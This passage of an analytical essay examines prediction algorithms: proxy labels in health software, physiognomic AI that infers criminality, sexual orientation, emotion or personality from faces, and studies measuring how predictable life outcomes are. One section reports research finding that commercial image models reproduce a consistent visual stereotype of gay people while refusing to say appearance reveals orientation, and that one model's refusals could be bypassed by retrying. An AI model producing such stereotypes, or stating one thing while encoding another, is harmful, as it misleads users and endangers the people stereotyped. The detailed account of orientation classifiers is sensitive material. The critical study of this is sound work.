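Other researchers have since developed routine checks based on this lesson. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers piloted on models of hospital readmission, includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the three targets using the records of only 1,024 patients. Cost is still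 used as a target. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a study of patients on Medicaid, America's public insurance for people with low incomes, checked its cost forecasts for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual cost. That comparison is the right check for budgeting, but the software in the Obermeyer study would have passed it.

Critics disagree about what kind of failure this was. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a proxy for need, and that the real objection is ethical, because cost is an inadequate proxy when access to care is unequal. A check that pooled all the patients might well have approved it, since sicker people cost more on average. But Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with illness separately for Black and White patients, and Jacobs and Wallach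 classify the result as a failure of predictive validity. Ordinary tests were therefore enough to detect the problem, as long as they were run separately by race.

### The theory-free ideal

Some people hope that, with enough data, a machine learning algorithm will find the patterns without anyone needing a prior view of the subject. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) call this the "theory-free ideal". They find it in talk of letting the data speak for themselves, and much earlier in Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist, who wanted to gather facts without any theory that might prejudice him.

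Part of Andrews and colleagues' criticism concerns labels. Nausea, sweating, a tight chest and pain in the neck and jaw are typical symptoms of a heart attack in women, but doctors have often diagnosed anxiety instead. A model trained on their diagnoses would learn to do the same. Andrews and colleagues conclude that a model trained on labelled examples predicts "the judgment of the labeler". That is right about diagnoses but too strong as a general rule, because some labels, such as hospital bills, are not anybody's opinion of how ill the patient is. In that case, the developer made the judgement by deciding to treat the bill as a measure of need.

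They also argue that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions, and cite a family of mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a college knows ten yes-or-no facts about each student, which makes 1,024 possible kinds of student, and that students of the same kind always have the same outcome. If the college has already seen 1,000 of the kinds, its records are compatible with every combination of staying and dropping out for the remaining 24, and there are more than 16 million of these. Averaged over all those combinations, every rule for guessing is right half the time. A rule can do better than chance only if some combinations are more likely than others, for instance because similar students tend to have similar outcomes, and the college has to assume this before it can learn from its records.

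*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) rejects the sceptics' view that the theorems show all learning algorithms to be equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms require the user to supply both data and a model, meaning a statement of the kinds of pattern to consider. The user can then reasonably demand that the algorithm do as well as possible with that model.

Andrews and colleagues get less support from the theorems than they suggest. The assumption that similar students have similar outcomes is so general that a defender could accept it and still deny having a theory of students. The theorems are also about inferring unseen labels from seen ones, so a college that made the right assumption would still be predicting whatever it had recorded as dropping out, which might not be what it cared about.

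Andrews and colleagues quote an older argument that fits the problem better. The biologist Richard Lewontin wrote in the 1970s that correlation has no content about the real world, so any statement about the world has to come from what the analyst brings in. This is also a reply to developers who say that a pattern must be real if it holds up on new patients. Andrews and colleagues agree that such patterns exist and dispute only what people conclude from them. The link between the software's scores and later spending was real, but it partly reflected access to care.

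They also argue that unstated assumptions go unchecked, as happened with the health software. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. It judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost, so it relied on the assumption that cost reflects health need instead of testing it. Andrews and colleagues mainly criticise studies that infer character from faces, none of which, they say, established construct validity.

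### When there is a better target, and when there is not

A defender can accept all of this and still call the mismatch an engineering fault that developers can fix by choosing a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues largely agree, writing that "label biases are fixable". Wang and colleagues list the mismatch among the flaws that design changes cannot easily fix, but their example is the health software, where a new target removed most of the measured bias.

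Changing the target from cost to illness worked there because hospitals also hold diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers could show that illness was the better target by comparing the scores with blood pressure and blood sugar readings. But diagnoses are an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer of them, however ill. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* deals with another flaw in health records, family histories of disease that are under-reported to different degrees in different racial groups. The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and the new target still relies on the health systems' assumption that these are the sickest.

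Nobody has a comparable second record of crime. Police files omit offences that no one reported and include arrests of innocent people. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that under these conditions more information can make a model worse. Two people might have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore predict arrests better, but crime worse, when it is given the neighbourhood.

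Their general rule is to leave a feature out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it goes up with the target and down with the true outcome, or the reverse. Applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the true outcome, which nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony cases from one American county, with real data on later arrests, and simulated the offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved the predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others, and the arrest data could not show which assumptions were true.

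The same approach gave a firmer result for health, where the researchers could check it. They used data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released and kept cost as the target, but withheld patients' past costs and demographic details from the model. The reduced model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and more of the patients it selected were Black.

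Researchers can sometimes build an independent record of one type of offence. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate speeding and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Burglary can't be measured this way. Where the true outcome is possible but expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample and using that to decide which features to keep.

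Job performance is difficult to label for another reason. Employers have plenty of records, but these conflict and it is unclear which to trust. Software that learns from managers' ratings will learn the managers' prejudices about race and gender along with anything they know about the work. American school districts tried a more objective target when they began scoring teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. One widely used scoring system also gave consistently lower marks to teachers in schools with more poor pupils, non-white pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach accept that better teachers might avoid those schools, but think it far more likely that the scores reflect the pupils' disadvantages. A district could find out more by assigning teachers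 to schools at random, but that would mean changing where teachers work in order to test the software.

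## Inferring character and emotion from faces

Some software classifies people only by how they look or sound, without any record of what they have done. It is based on physiognomy, the practice of judging character from outward appearance, usually the face. Many people believe in physiognomy. In *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 2,624 people from the Dutch population to imagine seeing a stranger's passport photograph. Just over half agreed, at least slightly, that they could learn something about the stranger's personality from it.

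Impressions of trustworthiness, intelligence and many other traits from faces probably have little or no accuracy, according to the research that Jaeger and colleagues review. People rely on them anyway when they vote, hire staff and sentence criminals, even after being told to ignore appearance. Those who believe most strongly in physiognomy are also more likely to support face-profiling software in hiring and policing.

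### Before computers

Greek and Chinese writers practised physiognomy in antiquity. The Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater made it fashionable in Europe at the end of the eighteenth century with illustrated essays. He held that good people were handsome and bad people ugly. A century later, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise "born criminals" by the structure of their faces. Galton merged photographs of people charged with crimes into composite portraits to find features that criminals shared, but he failed. Eugenicists catalogued differences in appearance between races as evidence that some were inferior, and the Nazis did the same with Jewish and Black people. Andrews and colleagues describe how this reasoning entered law. The American eugenicist Harry Laughlin drafted a model statute for sterilising people with "undesirable" characteristics, and Nazi Germany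 imitated it. By the end of the Nazi regime, doctors had sterilised over 400,000 people against their will.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) argue that computer vision has revived physiognomy. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer people's body composition, race or other protected status, character, capabilities or future from their physical or behavioural characteristics, or to rank people on these things. The definition covers inferences from voice, heart rate and way of walking. They even include software that only detects whether a picture contains a face, which they call "the crudest possible type of physiognomic judgment".

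Critics who define physiognomic AI broadly expect the complaint that their definition groups harmless tools with harmful ones. They accept it, replying that many common technologies do rest on physiognomic principles. But focusing a camera on a face involves no inference about the person's honesty, so evidence against software that scores honesty is not evidence against the camera. For weighing evidence, it works better to define physiognomic AI more narrowly, as software that infers character, identity or future conduct from a face, body or voice.

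### Photographs labelled "criminal"

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defend an experiment in which they trained software to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or visible scars, 730 labelled "criminal" and 1,126 "non-criminal". They removed the backgrounds, converted the pictures to greyscale and shrank them to 80 by 80 pixels. Their best model, a neural network, correctly classified 89.5 per cent of photographs not used in training. Labelling everybody a non-criminal would have been correct 61 per cent of the time. On average, the men labelled criminal had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together, and a smaller angle between the lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

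The labels were weak. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the Chinese police had published. Pictures of the other 400 came from a city police department under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot check them. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated court convictions as the truth.

The photographs were a bigger problem. The criminals' were government-issued, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. An estate agent's portrait is meant to appeal to customers. Critics suggested that the software had simply learned to detect smiles, which would fit the findings about lips and mouths. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for obvious expressions, and that Chinese students who looked at the typical faces saw no smiles. But the students did think the non-criminals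 looked more relaxed, which is also a difference in expression. Wu and Zhang also admitted that they had no information on the men's social class, and guessed that controlling for it would have lowered their accuracy.

When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as proof that the two groups of faces really differed. The result does show that the models had not just memorised the pictures. But shuffling also breaks any link between the label and the source of the photograph, so accuracy would also have fallen for a model that had learned only to recognise company portraits. In another check, they added visual noise to mask traces of particular cameras, and the neural network still scored 77 per cent, but that kind of noise would not hide differences in expression, such as a relaxed mouth.

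A later paper by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall reported 97 per cent accuracy. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) found several differences between the pictures that matched the labels perfectly. Every "criminal" picture was a printed mugshot digitised with the same model of camera. Every "non-criminal" picture was a photograph of a live person from one of five other collections. The mugshots had always been grey and came in a file format that keeps every detail. The other pictures were colour images in a format that discards some detail, and Hashemi and Hall converted them to grey. A neural network could have classified the pictures by any of these differences instead of by the faces.

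Hashemi and Hall had noticed that the sources differed but thought the effect would usually be negligible. Bowyer and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers had known of the danger for about a decade, since Torralba and Efros showed that standard classifiers can often tell which research dataset a picture comes from. The pictures also include people who were never convicted, because American police take mugshots on arrest. The journal retracted the paper.

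Bowyer and colleagues argue that better data would not make it possible to infer criminality from faces. They imagine a developer who must label five photographs of one person, taken before the person ever thought of crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Any other answer assumes that an intention, a deed or a verdict changes the face. Laws also vary, so the correct label for a marijuana smoker might differ between states.

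This argument counts against the claim that criminality itself shows in the face, but a defender could make a weaker claim. Poverty might age people's skin and also make them more likely to be arrested. Facial features would then correlate with arrests although neither caused the other, and the software would be detecting poverty. Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their method. They calculated that, because crime is rare, a man it flagged would have only a 4.4 per cent chance of being a criminal.

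### Photographs from a dating site

A 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski has withstood scrutiny better. They took 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating site, along with each user's stated sexual orientation. They ran the photographs through existing face-recognition software, which converts a face into a list of numbers to match pictures of the same person. Then they fitted a statistical model to predict orientation from the numbers. The study included only white people and left out bisexual people.

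| Photographs of each person | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 71% |
| Five | 91% | 83% |

Andrews and colleagues report the figures for one photograph as accuracy, but all four figures come from pairwise comparisons. Each is the chance that the model, shown one gay and one straight person, gives the gay person the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Someone using such software on a crowd would not have pairs known to contain exactly one gay person.

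In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, Kosinski and Wang apply the best of these results to a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 would be gay and 53 straight, and nine of the top ten would be gay. This is far better than picking at random, which would find seven gay men in every hundred, but the example assumes five photographs of each man.

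The study's interpretation of the result caused more trouble than the numbers. In an early version, Wang and Kosinski wrote that the result gave "strong support" to the theory that same-sex attraction comes from unusual hormone levels in the womb, which would also shape the face. The gay men in their sample had narrower jaws and larger foreheads on average than the straight men, and the lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than the straight women. The *Author Note* denies that the study was meant to explore the origins of sexual orientation, but treats the match with the hormone theory as a reason to trust the classifier. The match cannot support both the theory and the classifier, because it is weak evidence for the classifier if the theory is in doubt, and weak evidence for the theory if the classifier might be picking up make-up.

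Make-up could explain some of the differences that Kosinski and Wang found between gay and straight faces. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* points out that the average straight woman in the study's composite pictures seems to be wearing eyeshadow. Kosinski and Wang also found that the lesbians wore less eye make-up, smiled less and chose higher necklines, and that lesbians and straight men tended to wear baseball caps. Camera angle can matter too. A phone held above the eyes makes the forehead look larger and the jaw narrower, the same difference the study found between gay and straight men.

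Kosinski and Wang reply that face-recognition software concentrates on fixed features, since it has to recognise people from one picture to the next. This is partly right, but someone who always wears glasses or eyeshadow has them in every picture too. Kosinski and Wang also point out that they removed the backgrounds and that they got similar results on Facebook photographs. However, Facebook users also choose their own pictures, so that test shows only that the pattern holds on another website, not that it lies in the anatomy. Their strongest evidence is that the outline of the face alone was enough to get over 70 per cent of comparisons right for men and over 60 per cent for women. Eyeshadow cannot explain that, although beards and camera angles might explain some of it.

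Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with new dating photographs that were not limited to one race or country. The models again predicted sexual orientation, and were more accurate than people. Leuner found no link between orientation and head position, which weakens the explanation that the models relied on camera angle. The predictions also survived controls for facial hair and glasses, and did not change when people altered their appearance to fit gay or straight stereotypes. But another model could still predict orientation from pictures so blurred that little more than the main colours of the face and its immediate background remained. Such pictures do not show the shape of a jaw, so at least part of the signal must come from something other than facial structure, such as lighting, make-up or surroundings. Kosinski and Wang also list a second successful replication,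 from 2022.

Kosinski and Wang's last reply is that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming and fashion explain everything. A hostile government does not need to know why a classifier works, and they present the study as a warning about tools that companies and states already have. This is a good point, but the size of the threat depends on the explanation. Photographs from an American dating site show people openly looking for partners. In a country that punishes gay sex with death, gay men have strong reason to dress and pose like their straight neighbours. Software that relies on presentation may therefore fail on the people it would endanger most, but they could not hide from software that relies on bone structure.

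### What a successful model has found

Defenders of these studies argue that a model which works on new photographs must have found a real pattern. Wu and Zhang wrote that only the "intrinsic separability" of the two groups could explain their results. Critics can accept that the pattern exists and still dispute what it means, as with the health software.

Suppose a researcher has 500 government ID photographs of convicted men and 500 company portraits of men with clean records. One in ten of the convicted men is smiling, and nine in ten of the others are. A model that labels every unsmiling man a criminal will classify 450 men in each group correctly, or 90 per cent overall. It will do as well on new photographs from the same two sources. If the researcher photographs all 1,000 men in one room and asks them not to smile, the model will label every one a criminal and be right half the time.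 The difference in smiling was real, but it came from the occasions on which the original photographs were taken.

Andrews and colleagues add that physiognomists have never had a credible account of causes. They quote Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic of Lavater, who asked whether a man would start to feel schadenfreude if someone pressed his nose flat. Kosinski and Wang suggest that hormones might affect both behaviour and the face, that a person's character might alter their looks over time, and that good-looking people might become more outgoing because others treat them well. Any of these could be true. Doctors can use a symptom as a warning before anyone understands it, so a prediction can be useful without a known cause. The missing cause matters here because there are many rival explanations, and a high score on held-out photographs is consistent with all of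 them.

Researchers could tell many of them apart by designing the study differently.

| Possible source of the pattern | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Where the photographs came from | Use one source for both groups, or check how easily a model separates two sources of photographs of people with the same label |
| Expression | Ask everyone for a neutral face, and have people who do not know the labels check the results |
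| Grooming | Photograph the same people with and without make-up, glasses and beards, and see whether their scores change |
| Camera angle | Fix the height and distance of the camera |
| Social class | Compare people with similar incomes and schooling |
| Other people's reactions to the face | Choose an outcome that nobody decided after seeing the person |

Part of this has already been done for sexual orientation. *Emotion and Gender Typicality Cue Sexual Orientation Differently in Women and Men*, a study of how people perceive orientation, used two sets of pictures. One set was neutral laboratory photographs of 66 lesbians and 132 gay men, with equal numbers of straight people matched as closely as possible by age and ethnicity. The other came from online dating profiles. Researchers could train a model on the dating pictures and test it on the laboratory ones. If its success rate in pairwise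 comparisons fell to 50 per cent, the signal would be in how people presented themselves. If the rate hardly changed, the signal would probably be in the face. A result in between would give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with in the case of crime. Faces influence sentencing, and may well influence whom the police stop and whom witnesses pick out. If people with untrustworthy-looking faces are convicted more often for the same conduct, then even perfectly standardised photographs would show a difference between convicts and everyone else, and a model trained on them would learn the courts' prejudices. One of Wu and Zhang's results fits this explanation. They generated typical faces for each group and asked 50 students which looked more like criminals, and the students' answers tended to agree with the labels. In their reply to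 critics, Wu and Zhang described their aim as teaching machines to reproduce people's first impressions, a much more modest claim than their original one about criminals.

Some critics would object regardless of the test results. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023) places both studies in a tradition that used measurements of the body to justify a hierarchy with "prosperous straight white men at the top". Stark and Hutson call physiognomic AI unjust in principle and want legislators to abolish it. This objection does not show that the measurements are wrong, and using better photographs would not resolve it.

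### Faces that belong to nobody

A classifier can separate "gay" from "straight" faces even when the people pictured do not exist and so have no sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested two commercial models that can interpret and generate images, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, neither of which is its maker's newest. They started with 1,002 computer-generated faces and asked each model to make every face look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and either gay or straight.

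Google's model almost always complied. OpenAI's refused 17 to 30 per cent of requests, depending on which collection the face came from, and refused more often when the request included the word "gay". It sometimes refused a request and then carried out the same one on another try. In a pilot, the models had sometimes added extra people, often an apparent partner, or symbols such as rainbow flags, so the researchers told them not to add either.

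Both models were much less likely to guess. When Datta and colleagues showed them a single face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, the models consistently refused to answer, usually on the grounds that appearance cannot reveal sexual orientation. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused in 91 to 92 per cent of cases.

The researchers then trained separate classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. These were right for 83 to 84 per cent of the Google model's pictures and 87 to 88 per cent of OpenAI's. As a control, the researchers split the "gay" pictures into two random groups, and did the same with the "straight" ones. The classifiers could hardly tell the halves apart, scoring between 50 and 53 per cent. Further checks on zoom, background and expression did not change the overall finding.

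The classifiers' accuracy is not so surprising, because the instruction required the models to produce different pictures for the two requests. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the models have learned a consistent visual stereotype of gay people, which they reproduce in pictures while refusing to say that gay people look any particular way. It is also a clear counterexample to the defenders' argument, because the classifiers generalised well by detecting a real pattern, and that pattern was a stereotype.

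Such stereotypes can also appear in text. When Datta and colleagues gave the altered pictures back to the models and asked them to describe each person as a character in a novel, the descriptions differed systematically with the race and orientation in the original request, even when the starting face was the same. A rule against guessing someone's orientation does not cover this, because nobody asked the models to guess it.

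### Reading emotion

Emotions are more plausibly visible in a face than criminal tendencies are. Bowyer and colleagues, who reject any attempt to detect criminality, include emotion among the things that software can infer from faces with reasonable accuracy. They say that particular emotions are associated with known arrangements of facial features, and that nobody assumes an emotion shown in one picture is permanent.

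The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues examined the first of these claims in a large 2019 review. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in different ways, depending on their culture and the situation, and the same scowl can accompany different emotions or none, as when somebody is doing mental arithmetic. Stark and Hutson cite the review as showing that nobody can judge emotion just by looking at a face. That is a reasonable warning about individual cases, but it understates the average link between expressions and emotions.

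Software can be very good at detecting scowls and still be unreliable at detecting anger. Test scores may not reveal this. If developers label photographs by asking onlookers to name the emotion in each one, a high score means that the software's answers match the onlookers' answers, and the onlookers may all have misread the same scowl. Asking the people in the photographs what they felt would give better labels, although some would not know or would not say.

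Recruitment companies sold such software before anyone had answered these questions. Millions of job applicants have taken automated interviews run by HireVue, which announced in January 2021 that it would stop using facial analysis in its assessments. It continued to analyse applicants' intonation and behaviour. The change removed the most criticised input, but HireVue still inferred applicants' suitability for a job from outward signs, and nervousness can make a person's voice as misleading as their face.

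Lie detection goes a step further and infers dishonesty from signs of emotion. Andrews and colleagues describe a recent study of lie detection for remote job interviews. Researchers recorded participants' faces, head movements and pulse while the participants gave deliberately false descriptions of pictures. The resulting model was highly accurate, but the study had only four participants, who lied because a researcher had told them to and had no job at stake. An honest applicant who badly needs the work may well show more strain than any of them did.

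### Scoring first impressions

Claims about personality are also hard to test when people supply their own photographs. Kachur and colleagues had volunteers fill in a personality questionnaire and upload several pictures of themselves. They took their model's success as a sign of "a potential biological basis" for the link between face and character. But outgoing people may choose livelier pictures, which could also explain the result.

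Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, avoid this problem by claiming to predict only "apparent personality", meaning how a person comes across rather than what they are like. Their system, GlanceFace, uses Myers–Briggs, a popular scheme that sorts people into 16 types by four either/or questions, such as introvert or extravert. The training pictures came from large face collections and showed 3,092 people. The labels came from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on people's types. Because voters often disagree, the system gives more weight to labels with many votes and clear majorities.

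Chen and colleagues tested GlanceFace on 216 other people, combining its predictions from all the pictures of each one.

| | Correct type out of 16 | Average over the four either/or questions |
|---|---|---|
| GlanceFace | 26.4% | 71.4% |
| Standard face network | 19.0% | 69.0% |

From a single picture, GlanceFace identified the correct type 18.8 per cent of the time. The improvement on the either/or questions is small, and the comparison omits the simplest baseline, a rule that always gives the more common answer, which can score well without using the pictures.

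It is also doubtful whether the labels record first impressions. Website visitors who vote on a public figure have probably seen the person in interviews or films, or read about their life. Their votes may reflect the person's reputation, which the software then has to predict from a face. To measure first impressions, researchers would have to show only the photographs to people who don't recognise the public figures.

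Chen and colleagues caution that the patterns their model uses do not establish any real link between faces and personality, that nobody should use the predictions for high-stakes decisions, and that deployment requires consent and human oversight. They envisage a robot that adapts its conversation to the apparent personality type of someone it is meeting for the first time. But the robot would need to know what the person is actually like, and other people's impressions would help only if they were accurate. If an extravert looked shy, for example, the robot would talk to them as it would to an introvert.

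## How well individual lives can be predicted

Most institutions that forecast people's futures use records instead of faces. A university has a student's marks and attendance, and a court has a defendant's past arrests. Critics make two claims about such forecasts that are easy to confuse. One is that human lives are unpredictable in principle, so no amount of data or computing power would be enough. The other is that current methods, with the data available, forecast most things badly. Philosophical argument alone could establish the first claim, but the second depends on experiments, and better experiments could overturn it.

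### The argument from complexity

Birhane addresses whether individual lives can be predicted in principle. She treats people and societies as complex adaptive systems, whose many parts react to one another and to their surroundings, and change as they do so. She draws on a school of cognitive science that sees a person as a living body, always adjusting to its circumstances, with "more in common with hurricanes than with statues". Her main premise comes from Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, who argued that nobody can compress a complex system without losing some of its complexity, so a proper model would have to be as complex as the system itself.

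1. A person is a complex adaptive system, open to influences from outside.
2. Any model simpler than the person leaves something out.
3. The system has no natural boundary, so the modeller decides what to leave out and can never be certain that it was irrelevant.
4. The parts interact in non-linear ways, so a small omission can have a large effect.
5. Therefore no model can predict a particular person's actions with precision.

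Birhane says that more data and computing power would not solve the problem, because people are "unpredictable in principle". But she allows that a modeller may, under certain conditions, be able to predict someone's general tendencies as a statistical probability, because people have habits and societies have norms and conventions.

That concession covers most of what institutions want. A benefits office wants the probability of one event, not a forecast of everything a claimant will do next year. A model can ignore nearly everything about a person and still do well on a narrow question, as long as what it ignores has little bearing on the answer. No hurricane model contains every gust, but forecasters can usually tell a day ahead which stretch of coast to evacuate. Birhane also repeats a remark that a portrait, a shop mannequin and a pig can each be a good model of a human being, depending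 on whether one wants to remember a friend, buy clothes or study biology. A university could similarly defend its dropout score as a good model for its particular purpose.

The point about boundaries implies that perfect prediction is impossible, and it is also a reason to keep testing a model after it goes into use. A model that has worked for years can fail when something its builders left out starts to matter, as a pandemic did for forecasts of employment. But researchers can't tell from this argument how large the errors will be. The forecasts could barely beat guessing or be right nine times out of ten, so researchers have to make forecasts and score them.

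### R-squared, F1 and skill

R-squared, written R², compares a model's errors with the errors of somebody who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

Suppose four pupils finish school with grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The average is 3.0.

| Actual grade | Guessing the average | Weak model | Strong model |
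|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Sum of squared errors | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| R² | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A perfect model would score 1. The weak model scores 0.10, and its prediction for every pupil is off by three quarters of a grade point. A model can get a negative score on people it was not trained on if it does worse than predicting the average for everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers count the event as 1 and its absence as 0, and measure how far the predicted probability was from that value.

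F1 is for yes-or-no answers. It combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of cases caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The imaginary fraud model from earlier, with recall of 80 per cent and precision of about 17 per cent, has an F1 of 0.29. This is much closer to its precision than to its recall, because F1 is high only when both are high. If half the claims had been fraudulent, the same model would have had an F1 of 0.80.

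Skill, a term from weather forecasting, is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline. If a forecaster is right about rain on 82 per cent of days, and predicting "the same as today" is right on 80 per cent, the forecaster's skill is two percentage points. Studies of life outcomes usually calculate skill by subtracting the R² of a very simple model from the R² of a complex one.

### American families

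In 2017, 160 teams of researchers entered a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They used data from a study that recruited extra unmarried parents and has followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. The organisers gave the teams thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced material hardship, eviction, a layoff or job training. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

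In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported that even the teams' best predictions were not very accurate. The highest R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A simple regression on four variables chosen by a subject expert did almost as well. The error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, so very different methods tended to fail on the same families.

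To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. Freiesleben and Zezulka sort the findings into three sources of error. Some survey answers were too coarse or contained mistakes, some important facts were never asked about, and some events happened after the last survey. One girl, for example, did better at school than the models predicted because she had a strong circle of supporters outside her immediate family, which the surveys had not asked about. A better questionnaire could reduce the first two kinds of error, but a questionnaire filled in when a child is 9 cannot record what happens to her at 12. Interviews with 40 families cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source.

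Six outcomes are also too few to say much about lives in general. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study and the same years to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. Their automated procedure trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, picked the best one on part of the data and scored it on another part. On the outcomes that were also in the contest, the procedure did about as well as the winning teams.

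| Outcome at age 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
| Median of outcomes about parents only | 0.11 |
| Median of outcomes about the child only | 0.02 |
| Median of all 484 | 0.03 |

An R² of 0.03 means that the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.5 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average every time. For household income, the reduction is about 31 per cent. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

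The median skill was 0.01, measured against a regression on a single, automatically selected feature. Even among the most accurate tenth of the winning models, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. Skill was higher for height, at about 0.3, because the one-feature model used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the two-feature model almost matched the best of the thousands of complex models. Those models' predictions therefore reflected little more than the fact that boys grow taller and that tall children usually become tall teenagers.

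The results come from half of the available sample, 2,121 families. Cantrell and colleagues are holding back the other half to check their findings once reviewers have commented. They used standard methods from free software libraries and did not tailor any model to its outcome. The 484 outcomes are those the survey asked about and the researchers could use. They include some that no institution is likely to forecast, such as how many school days a teenager eats breakfast and whether the home was dark inside. The median is therefore a better measure of how well survey answers can be predicted than of how well the outcomes that risk scores are sold to forecast can be.

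A government agency's forecasts could be more or less accurate than those of these models. An agency may hold records on far more people, and it often forecasts weeks or months ahead, while these models forecast outcomes six years ahead. But it usually knows much less about each person. It also has to apply a model trained on past cases to new ones after circumstances have changed, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years. Nobody acted on these forecasts, so they could not change the outcomes, but an agency's forecasts might.

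### Who will have a child

Small samples could easily explain the poor predictions in the American contest, which had several times as many variables as families. A Dutch contest did not have this limitation. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 147 researchers who used information up to 2020 to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. All of them worked with a detailed national survey, and a smaller group then got access to government registers covering the whole population. The registers recorded income, jobs, education, housing and partners, and linked each person to their relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

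| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | About 4 million |
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 using basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 using only people's stated intentions | 0.64 | Not available |

The best models easily beat the demographic baseline. They had a much smaller advantage over a model that used only people's answers about whether they expected to have more children and how soon. Only 38 per cent of the survey entries beat that model. When the researchers removed data on intentions from the winning survey model, its F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

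The two F1 scores in the table are not directly comparable, because having a child was more common in the survey data and F1 rises with the base rate. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's 0.59. The survey's test set had only 395 people, so that small lead could be due to chance. More surprisingly, the register model did no better despite training on four million examples, compared with about a thousand for the survey model. This is presumably partly because tax records do not show whether people want children.

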